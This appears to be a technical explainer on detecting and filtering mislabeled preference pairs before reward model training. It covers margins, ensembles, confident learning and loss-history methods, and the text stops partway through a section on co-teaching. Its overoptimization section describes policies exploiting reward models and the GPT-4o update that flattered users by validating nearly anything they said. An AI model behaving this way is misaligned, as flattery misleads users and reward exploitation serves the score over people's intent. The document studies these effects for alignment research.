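# Detecting and Filtering Mislabeled Preference Pairs Before Reward Model Training

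## Preference labels, reward models and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and labels the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then use these scores to train the language model, called the policy. Some of the annotators' labels are wrong. Preference data cleaning means trying to find these labels and correct or remove them before training the reward model.

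Each record in the dataset is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes several pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. In one pair, whose label few people would dispute, the prompt asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected response gives an address with a warning that it may be out of date.

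### From a label to a gradient

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer on top, which outputs a number. The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes; adding ten to every score would change nothing. The margin m of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

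loss = −log σ(m).

A margin below zero means the reward model ranks the pair in the opposite order to its label. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, give the gradient of this loss as −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin. Gradient descent therefore pushes each pair's margin upward, with a weight of σ(−m).

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Gradient weight |
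|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column shows why a wrong label matters most late in training. At the start, all margins are near zero and every pair has a weight of about 0.5, so the correct labels dominate the gradient because they outnumber the wrong ones. As the correctly labeled pairs reach positive margins, they contribute little to the gradient. Updates that raise their margins also lower the margin of a mislabeled pair that resembles them. Once the correct pairs have margins of +3 and the mislabeled pair has a margin of −3, the mislabeled pair has about twenty times the weight of each correct pair. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the general rule that swapping the two responses of a pair multiplies its gradient by −exp(m), and exp(3) is about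 20.

Suppose a hundred similar pairs have a true margin of 3, and ten of them are mislabeled. At that margin, the ninety correct pairs push the margin up with a total weight of 4.3, and the ten wrong ones push it down with 9.5. The two sides balance at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. To lower the training loss further, the model has to memorize the ten wrong pairs using details specific to each, which becomes easier with every additional pass over the data. Lambert says reward models are usually trained for a single pass to avoid overfitting.

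The factor of twenty holds for pairs that are otherwise alike. Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update also depends on how far apart the two responses lie in the model's internal representation. Two programs that differ by one bug lie close together, so the pair gets a weak update even when the model misranks it. A low margin can therefore mean that the model has hardly learned from a correctly labeled pair.

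The same weighting appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, a method for training the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Random flips and systematic errors

Suppose that A would beat B with probability p under careful labeling, and that some accident, a misclick or a lapse of attention, reverses the recorded label with probability e whatever the pair. The dataset shows A as chosen if A won and the label stood, or if B won and the label flipped. The observed probability is then

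q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.74. Subtracting one half from each side gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so q stays on the same side of one half as p as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The flips therefore preserve the order of the two responses but shrink the log-odds margin between them, from 2.20 to 1.05 in this example. The margin shrinks more for strong preferences. At the same e, it drops from 4.60 to 1.35 when p = 0.99, but only from 0.41 to 0.24 when p = 0.6.

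Shrunken margins make the order harder to recover from a finite dataset. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) correct the DPO loss for a known flip rate e and bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data at e = 0.2 and 25 times as much at e = 0.4. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, so these figures are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact requirements.

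Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find that the trained model's error stays near zero as the flip rate rises if the two kinds of response are well separated and samples are plentiful, though at a flip rate of one half the model performs at chance. Results in practice look broadly similar. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary, accuracy on the RewardBench test fell only from 0.84 to 0.76.

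Random flips therefore cause harm through limited data and memorization. Systematic errors are worse because the error rate depends on what is in the pair. Suppose annotators cannot check mathematical proofs and tend to pick the more confident one, so 70% of their labels on these prompts are reversed. With e = 0.7, the formula turns a true preference of 0.9 into an observed 0.34. The labels now favor the worse proof, and collecting more of them from the same annotators only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

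*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows that when an input has a high chance of being mislabeled, the wrong label dominates the gradient direction. *CleanRM* (2026) proves a similar result with separate error rates for good responses marked bad and bad ones marked good. Both papers analyze single responses rather than pairs, but the argument does not require this. The result complicates cleaning because, where wrong labels are the local majority, the reward model learns them first, and the pairs left with negative margins are the correctly labeled ones.

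### Mislabeled pairs, near ties and contested pairs

"Noisy" is a loose word for preference data, and it covers pairs that have little in common.

A preference pair is mislabeled if the annotator would reverse the label on careful review, or if such a review would show that the label contradicts the intended standard. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response amounts to "That's a tough one", while the rejected response gives sensible advice about splitting up the material and staying rested. The pair's average margin across ten reward models was −5.86.

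In a near tie, the responses are so close in quality that either label is defensible. For example, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine, and one response asks what kind of running while the other asks what kind of program. The average margin is 0.0027. The label is not an error, so flipping it would be about as useful as keeping it.

A contested pair is one that careful people label differently because they value different things. Suppose a patient with a serious diagnosis asks how long people usually live with it. One response gives the median survival time immediately, while the other first asks how much the patient wants to know. A reader who prioritizes candor and a reader who prioritizes gentleness will label this pair differently, and they will still disagree after reviewing it again.

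Im and Li model the first two kinds separately. For mislabeling, they flip each label at a fixed rate. For uncertainty, they draw each label with a probability that depends on the gap in true reward, so labels on close pairs are nearly random. Both models assume a single true reward, as does the Bradley–Terry model, but a contested pair may not have one. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course describes preferences as multidimensional and compressed into one number. If annotators split evenly over the diagnosis question, the best-fitting margin is zero, the same as for the two replies about running.

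The split also can't be seen when each pair has only one label. This matters because disagreement is common. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, but that figure alone is not enough to determine how many of the disputed labels were mistakes.

### Overoptimization

Developers apply a reward model to a policy in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods move the output away from that of the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is conventionally calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

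The standard account of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its score as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

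The small model's score kept climbing. The gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. Overoptimization is the stretch past that turning point, where more KL divergence or a larger n still raises the reward model's score while the gold reward stalls or drops. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Here α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, β sets how soon the curve bends, and the peak is at d = α/(2β). They chose this form from results up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but repeating the same comparisons four times gave no gain.

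Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted reward model does badly on new pairs from its own dataset. In overoptimization, which can happen even when the reward model passes its validation tests, the policy earns high scores that no longer reflect what people wanted.

Cleaner labels could not prevent all overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the response with the higher gold reward was always labeled as the chosen one, yet the gold reward still eventually fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues also work through a simple case in which the learned score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold reward rises by only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each unit of score. If the two variances are equal, the expected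 gold reward rises half as much as the score. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but never makes the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall in their experiment mainly to responses unlike anything in the training data, where patterns the reward model had learned, such as "longer is better", stop holding.

Random label errors plausibly act as noise here, reducing the gain from optimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. The trend held in their tests even when simulated annotator noise changed a third of the labels. Because of the logarithm, losing data reduces the gain only slightly. If flips at a rate of 0.2 cut the useful size of a 300,000-pair dataset by a factor of 2.8,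 the achievable gain falls by about 4%. This estimate is rough because it combines two results from different settings, but it suggests that a large dataset can tolerate a good deal of random error.

Systematic label errors are a second source of overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues name but leave out of their experiment. When labels differ from what people intend, a reward model can fit them perfectly and still train the policy toward the wrong behavior. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose training included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model would validate nearly anything a user said, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. Those ratings were not preference pairs, but a preference for flattery can enter pairwise labels just as easily.

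### The four steps of cleaning

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods and defines the task as identifying unreliable pairs, then removing or correcting them. The full procedure has four steps.

1. Score each pair for how suspect its label looks. The score may be the average margin over several reward models, the loss during training, or the verdict of another language model that acts as a judge.

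2. Set a threshold; the pairs beyond it are the flagged pairs. In their margin-based method Yeh and Li flag the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the lowest margins and report whichever share works best. The choice trades precision, the share of flagged pairs that are mislabeled, against recall, the share of mislabeled pairs that the method flags. If 10,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 are mislabeled, flagging 20% sweeps in at least 10,000 sound ones, however good the scores are.

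3. Treat the flagged pairs. The options are to discard them, to flip their labels, or to send them back for a fresh judgment.

4. Train the final reward model on the treated dataset. It should start from a fresh copy of the base language model, because any model that produced the scores in the first step by training on the original pairs has already absorbed some of their errors. Yeh and Li skip the separate reward model in their main tests and train a policy on the cleaned pairs directly, with DPO.

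## Margins and disagreement among reward models trained on the same data

A pair's margin under a trained reward model is one measure of how suspect its label looks. But a single model's margin depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training pairs. Wang and colleagues introduced a version of the method that reduces this effect by training ten reward models and averaging their margins.

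### Ten reward models on HH-RLHF

All ten models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different random order. HH-RLHF has about 170,000 comparisons, of which Wang and colleagues kept 10% for validation. If m₁, …, m₁₀ are the ten margins of one pair, its mean and spread (the standard deviation) are

μ = (m₁ + … + m₁₀) / 10 and s = √( [(m₁ − μ)² + … + (m₁₀ − μ)²] / 10 ).

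About 25% of the training pairs had a mean margin below zero, even though every model had trained on those pairs with the recorded label. A follow-up paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), applied the method to OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit post summaries and found a negative mean margin for about 15% of pairs.

One test of whether low margins point to wrong labels used GPT-4 to relabel the validation pairs, which were sorted by mean margin and divided into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the recorded labels in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

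GPT-4 would reverse about 84% of the labels in the lowest group, but that group is only about 3% of the validation set. Flagging every pair with a margin below zero includes many more pairs, up to a point in the ranking where GPT-4 agrees with close to half of the labels. If agreement rises steadily with rank between those two points, GPT-4 would reverse about 65% of the flagged labels. Flipping all of them would then introduce roughly one new error for every two it removed.

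These figures also depend on GPT-4 being right. In the follow-up, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. The 93% is well above the 60 to 70% the follow-up cites for crowd workers on preference datasets, so the comparisons in this check were probably easier than typical HH-RLHF pairs.

Wang and colleagues ran a second test that does not need GPT-4. They sorted the training pairs by mean margin, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels of those pairs fixed this. Models trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and the remaining tenths produced useful models. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, because the training loss fell quickly to zero while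 the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model had learned superficial patterns.

The result for the lowest fifth does not establish that those pairs are mislabeled. Their labels contradict the ten models, which rank most validation pairs correctly, so a new model trained only on these pairs will learn something close to the opposite ranking and score below one half. This would happen even if every label in the lowest fifth were sincere and considered, for example if they came from a minority of annotators who consistently valued candor over gentleness. The test does show that these labels follow a pattern, since random labels would have given an accuracy of about one half.

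The 25% figure also partly reflects the makeup of HH-RLHF. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. Similar responses have true margins near zero, where a small estimation error can change the sign, so some of the 25% are near ties. When the experimenters flipped labels at random, the confidence of reward models trained on HH-RLHF fell sooner than that of models trained on most other datasets, which suggests that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

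### What the mean and the spread measure

The mean margin across the ten models measures how strongly the dataset as a whole supports a label, while the spread measures how much that margin depends on the training run. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) notes that when all the models train on identical data, the variance of their scores isolates variability due to the reward model rather than to the data. The spread therefore does not measure how much annotators disagree. If annotators are evenly split on a pair, all ten margins can be near zero, which makes the spread small.

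Here are three invented pairs. The fourth column assumes that margins are normally distributed across training runs.

| Pair | Mean | Spread | Expected number of models (of ten) with a negative margin | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 0.5 | 10 | The label conflicts with the rest of the data |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | Near tie, or evenly contested |
| C | −0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | The data do not settle the ranking |

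Pair A is the natural candidate for flipping or review. Its mean margin is below zero by four times the spread, so a reward model trained on another shuffle of the data would almost certainly give it a negative margin too.

For pair B, the models disagree on the sign of the margin, but all of them score the two responses close together. A reward model would learn little from either label. The margin can also be this small when there is a real difference between the responses that the models failed to learn.

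Pair C has a lower mean than B, so a ranking by mean alone treats it as more suspect, even though there is almost no evidence that its label is wrong. Its ten margins might run from −4 to +4, and the standard error of their mean is about 0.8, four times the size of the mean. Half of the models rank the pair as labeled, some by large margins. A rule that flips every pair with a mean below zero would still flip C. The pair is a good candidate for a fresh human label, since the models have learned so little about it.

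A large spread does not always signal a problem with a pair. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean margin, divided them into twenty equal groups, and averaged the spread within each. The average was low in the middle groups and higher at both ends. In the follow-up, the pairs with the largest spreads mainly had strong preferences. Among their published examples, the clearest pair, about refusing to give a singer's home address, has a mean margin of 9.16 and a spread of 0.99, while the near tie about running has a spread of 0.22. Discarding the pairs with the largest spreads would therefore remove many of the best ones.

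Wang and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how well they resist large label errors, and that pairs with large differences contain simple patterns that are not robust. Part of the U may come from scale. If the ten models differed only in the scale of their scores, and that scale varied by 10% from run to run, the spread would be 0.92 for the address pair and 0.59 for the pair about studying for a test, which has a mean of −5.86. The recorded spreads are 0.99 and 0.75. The ratio of the mean to the spread is therefore a better guide than the spread alone.

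Pair C is an extreme case. In the follow-up's histogram for HH-RLHF, the spreads only reach about 1.2. Either the ten models had little uncertainty about most pairs, or they were too similar for the spread to measure it.

### Large and consistent differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a theoretical reason to prefer pairs with large score differences. They start from the fact that most pairs have a single label. Let p be the chance that an annotator would prefer the response recorded as chosen. If very many people labeled the pair, its loss at margin m would be

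expected loss = −[p log σ(m) + (1 − p) log σ(−m)].

When a preference pair has only one label, training uses the loss −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses. This treats p, the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response, as 1. Measuring p directly is too expensive. By one calculation, estimating a p of 0.5 to within ten percentage points takes 97 annotations at 95% confidence and 34 at 75%.

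The two losses differ by (1 − p)m. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset and arrive at

error = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(m²),

where E and Var are the average and variance over pairs. The factor in brackets shrinks when p is high on average and when it varies little. If every pair has p = 0.8, the factor is 0.04. If half the pairs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 1, the average is the same but the factor doubles to 0.08. "Consistent" therefore refers to similarity between pairs in the dataset, whereas the spread in the ten-model method refers to different models scoring the same pair.

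One weakness of the derivation is that writing the error as a product treats p and m as unrelated, yet Lin and colleagues estimate p as σ(m). Under that estimate, the squared difference for a single pair is zero at m = 0, peaks near m = 1.3 and then falls, so exact ties are harmless by this measure. The conclusion holds up better for gradients, which training uses. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the margin is σ(m) − p, and the slope of the loss actually used is σ(m) − 1. These differ by 1 − p, whose mean square is exactly the factor in brackets. The gradient from a single label is therefore off by about 0.5 on a near tie, but by only 0.05 on a pair with p = 0.95.

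The argument also assumes that p is at least one half, which means that no label contradicts the majority of annotators. It therefore addresses near ties but not mislabeled pairs, and the filter built on it has the same limitation. Lin and colleagues train one reward model, score each training pair by the absolute difference |r(A) − r(B)|, and keep the pairs with the largest values. The pair about studying for a test would score 5.86, high enough to be kept. As defined, the filter removes near ties and keeps confident errors. One of their results suggests that the sign of the difference may have mattered in practice. When they kept the pairs with the lowest scores instead, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, lower than near ties alone would explain.

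GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs twelve times each to test whether the score tracks p. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, more than half got a unanimous verdict, and GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, fewer than 40% got a unanimous verdict, and GPT-4 agreed with the label less than half the time. Repeated answers from one judge measure that judge's consistency, so they are only indirect evidence of how much people would agree.

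Lin and colleagues then filtered HH-RLHF to between 40% and 90% of its size, trained reward models on what was left, and used those models to train policies. The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the one the dataset marks as chosen. It shows the size that did best for each kind of subset.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
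|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filtered subsets did best in all four cases, beating the full data by 5 to 11 points. Some of this is probably luck, because picking the best of several sizes after seeing the results inflates the score. For Mistral, a random 60% of the data beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which suggests how large the noise is. The filtered reward models also ranked about as many test pairs correctly as the ones trained on random subsets. Their average predicted probability for the recorded label was higher, so they were more confident but not more accurate.

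Large margins alone do not make a good dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The differences in accuracy depended on both the margins and how well the training comparisons connected to the test responses. A filter that keeps only clear-cut pairs may weaken those connections. Lin and colleagues suspect a similar problem. Performance tended to drop when they kept less than about half of the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

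### Held-out margins

Lin and colleagues' reward model scored pairs it had trained on, and so did the ten models behind the 25% figure. A model can memorize wrong labels in its training data. If a mislabeled pair would get a margin of −2 from a model that had never seen it, a model that has memorized it might give it +1.5, making the label look correct. Averaging ten models does not help, because all ten trained on the same wrong label and can all memorize it. The pair might then have a mean margin of +1.5 and a small spread, like a correctly labeled pair.

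Training on a preference pair biases a reward model toward the pair's recorded label. Scoring pairs with models that trained on them therefore mainly lowers recall, because some mislabeled pairs are not flagged. If a pair still has a clearly negative margin after training, its label is, if anything, more suspect.

The problem gets worse the longer the models train. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on training and validation pairs rose at nearly the same rate during the first pass. In later passes, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled or fell. In the follow-up, validation accuracy peaked at about 0.7 after around 4,500 steps, close to the end of the first pass. A single model therefore gives about 30% of unseen pairs a negative margin, while the ten-model mean is negative on 25% of training pairs. The comparison is rough because it sets a single model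 against an average of ten, but it suggests that training for one pass hides only a modest share of the errors. After three or four passes, the in-sample margins would be much less useful.

The agreement figures for GPT-4 came from validation pairs, which none of the ten models had trained on. They are evidence that margins can identify errors in held-out pairs, but they probably overstate how well the method finds errors in the training pairs, which are the ones a developer wants to clean.

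Cross-validation gives every training pair a held-out margin:

1. Divide the dataset into, say, four parts. Keep pairs that share a conversation in the same part, or the model will have seen near-copies of the pairs it scores.
2. Train a reward model on three of the parts and compute margins for the fourth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the fourth once.

This gives one margin per pair and takes about as much compute as three full training runs. Getting a mean and a spread requires repeating it with new divisions of the data, and ten repeats would take as much compute as thirty full runs. Compute was already a concern with ten full runs, and the follow-up lists it as a limitation.

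*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) has a different aim but describes a design that needs less compute. Each ensemble member gave every pair a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and so ignored about half of the data. In an ensemble of ten trained this way, an average of five members do not train on a given pair. Their margins on that pair provide a held-out mean and spread, with no more compute than the original method. But each member learns from half as many pairs, so its margins are noisier.

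Held-out margins solve the problem of memorization but not the problem of systematic error. If annotators usually favor the worse of two mathematical proofs, a model trained on their labels learns that preference and applies it to held-out proofs.

### Confident learning

Even with held-out margins, we need a threshold for how negative a margin must be before we treat a pair as mislabeled. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set the threshold from the data. They designed their procedure for ordinary classification, such as labeling photographs. It needs only the recorded labels and held-out predicted probabilities, which they compute with four-fold cross-validation.

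The simplest rule would flag an example whenever the model's most probable class differs from its label. For preference pairs, this is the same as flagging every margin below zero. Northcutt and colleagues use it as a baseline and show that it fails when a model is more confident about some classes than about others. Their own method gives each class j a threshold

tⱼ = the average predicted probability of class j, over the examples labeled j.

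An example counts as a likely member of class j if its predicted probability for j reaches the threshold tⱼ. If it reaches the thresholds for several classes, it counts only toward the most probable of them. If it reaches none, it is not counted. The method flags examples that count toward a class other than their label.

Confident learning needs some adaptation for preference pairs, because every pair carries the same label, "the chosen response is better". One option is to put the two responses in random order and use the classes "first is better" and "second is better". By symmetry, both classes have about the same threshold t. If t is 0.65, the method flags a pair when the model gives the opposite label a probability of at least 0.65, which means a margin of −0.62 or lower. Pairs with margins between −0.62 and 0.62 are not counted toward either class, so most near ties are not flagged.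 In this form, confident learning is a margin threshold that adjusts to the model's overall confidence.

Separate thresholds are useful when the classes reflect a likely bias. Suppose the classes are "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better", and the reward model has learned to favor length. Its average confidence might be 0.75 on pairs labeled "longer" and 0.60 on pairs labeled "shorter". To flag a pair labeled "shorter", the model must give the longer response a probability of at least 0.75, which is a margin of −1.10 or lower. To flag a pair labeled "longer", it must give the shorter response a probability of at least 0.60, which is a margin of −0.41 or lower. The separate thresholds correct for some of the length bias that a single cutoff would carry into the cleaned dataset.

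The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 pairs are labeled "shorter", of which 600 count as "shorter", 150 as "longer" and 250 as neither. Northcutt and colleagues scale up the 600 and the 150 so that they add up to 1,000, which gives an estimate of 200 errors. The user can then remove either the 150 pairs that count as "longer" or the 200 pairs with the lowest predicted probability of "shorter".

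The method provably finds all the wrong labels and no others if the model's errors are too small to move any probability across its threshold, and if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The second condition is hard to defend for preference data because annotators make more mistakes on difficult prompts and close pairs, whichever response is better. Wang and colleagues tried conventional methods for noisy labels and judged them poorly suited to preference modeling because such methods usually ignore the content of each example.

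*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the label errors that confident learning found in CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset of small photographs, with human judgments of the same images, and found that they matched poorly. There is little reason to expect a better match on preference pairs, because people agree far less about chatbot replies than about what a photograph shows.

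### Shared errors

Agreement among ten models that a label is wrong is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If each model independently misranks a correctly labeled pair 30% of the time, all ten will misrank it about 6 times in a million. If they always make the same mistakes, all ten will misrank it 30% of the time. In general, M models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ provide as much information as M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent models, so ten models with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much as about 1.2 independent ones.

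The reward models in the ten-model method are likely to make the same mistakes. They start from one base model, so they inherit its representation of text and its weaknesses, and they learn from the same labels. They differ mostly in the order of the data. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists the usual sources of variety when one model is fine-tuned several times: the random starting values of the last layer, the shuffling of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. It concludes that the fine-tuned models stay close to their starting point and differ little from one another. The models in some ensembles share even more. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze a 2-billion-parameter model and trained ten small output layers on top of it, each with about 2,000 weights.

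Gleave and Irving tested whether the reward models in an ensemble disagree most on the pairs where the ensemble is most wrong. To get a right answer for each pair, they trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. Larger ensembles and larger models helped a little. In a related test on human labels, choosing pairs for annotation by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that fine-tuning from one base model had made the members too similar.

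In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for every task. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation pairs. But when each model picked the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the model making the choice tended to repeat its errors, rating its choices higher than the other models did.

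These experiments used responses from a policy, which can be quite unlike the pairs in a preference dataset, but the same mechanism should still affect cleaning. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a rough estimate of its size, based on small language models that shared the first part of their training and then trained separately. Models that shared the first half disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. Extrapolating the paper's formula to models that share 90% gives a reduction of 82%. The paper's measure of disagreement behaves like a variance, so the reductions in standard deviation would be about 39% and 58%. The reduction may be larger still for reward models, which usually share all of their pretraining, and with it nearly all the data they see. The estimate comes from next-word prediction in small models,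 so it should not be used as a correction factor for reward margins.

The result for pair A is therefore less decisive than it looked. Its mean of −2.0 was four spreads from zero, with a spread of 0.5. With independently pretrained models, the spread might have been 1.2 or more, and the mean might have moved too. The small spread shows that reshuffling the data would not change the result, but a differently built model might still disagree.

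Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also explain that a larger ensemble of the same kind cannot fix this, because an error that every member makes produces no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors even among models with different pretraining. In one case, all the members gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Separate pretraining removes some shared errors, but the members still learn from the same labels, so if those labels favor long answers, every model will too. In a committee of reward models that different developers built on different data, the members share fewer errors.

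## Loss and training history as signs of a wrong label

At any one point in a reward model's training, loss and margin rank pairs identically, because the loss, −log σ(m), falls steadily as the margin m rises. Loss-based methods also track each pair's loss over the course of training, and some drop suspect pairs before training ends.

Tracking a pair's loss throughout training helps detect a wrong label that the model eventually memorizes. Suppose a mislabeled pair has margins of −2, −0.5 and +1.5 after the first, second and third passes over the data. The final margin looks like that of a correctly labeled pair, but the three losses are 2.13, 0.97 and 0.20, which average 1.10. A correctly labeled pair with margins of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0 has an average loss of 0.23.

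Averaging losses also gives a different ranking from averaging margins. Margins of −3 and +3 have the same average as two margins of zero, but their mean loss is 1.55 rather than 0.69. A high mean loss can therefore come from a consistently low margin or an unstable one, so some methods also record the variance of the loss.

### Why networks learn consistent patterns first

All of this depends on wrong labels being learned later than correct ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a small network 100 times, each time for one pass through the data with new starting weights and a new shuffle. On real images, the network got many examples right in nearly every run, or wrong in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, how often the network got each example right varied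 no more than chance would produce. Real data evidently contain patterns that many examples share, and the network learns these within one pass.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, explains this by how gradients add up. If two examples' gradients each have a shared component and an equally large component specific to the example, the shared component in their sum is twice as large as either specific one. The weights therefore move mostly in the direction that helps both examples. Among a hundred similar preference pairs with ten flipped labels, the flipped pairs cancel ten of the correct ones in the shared direction. The remaining shared component is still eighty times as large as the component specific to any one pair, so the loss on the flipped pairs rises at first.

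Chatterjee tested the idea on handwritten digits by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training images. The network eventually fitted every label in every version, but it learned the intact labels faster than the shuffled ones. With 25% or 50% shuffled, most of the drop in loss during the first steps came from the intact examples, and most of the later drop came from the shuffled ones.

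*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier. Early in training, the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels of mislabeled examples, and later it memorizes their wrong labels. The proof assumes two clusters of high-dimensional inputs whose centers are much closer together than the clusters are wide. It also assumes that a random fraction of the labels are replaced with coin flips, so the correct labels are always the majority.

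How long the early phase lasts depends on the model. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), an image classifier had memorized nearly all of its wrong labels by the 50th pass. Reward models usually train for one or two passes, but they are far larger and start from a pretrained language model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, validation accuracy already peaked near the end of the first pass.

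During the first pass through the training data, the model computes the loss on each pair before it updates on that pair, so first-pass losses are held-out measurements. They require no extra computation, whereas cross-validated margins require several training runs. However, the model is still nearly untrained when it scores pairs near the start of the pass.

### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

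Small-loss selection computes the loss of every example in a batch, keeps the share with the lowest loss and updates the network on those alone. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, vary the share over time. If τ is the proportion of wrong labels, which they assume is known, pass T keeps a fraction

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

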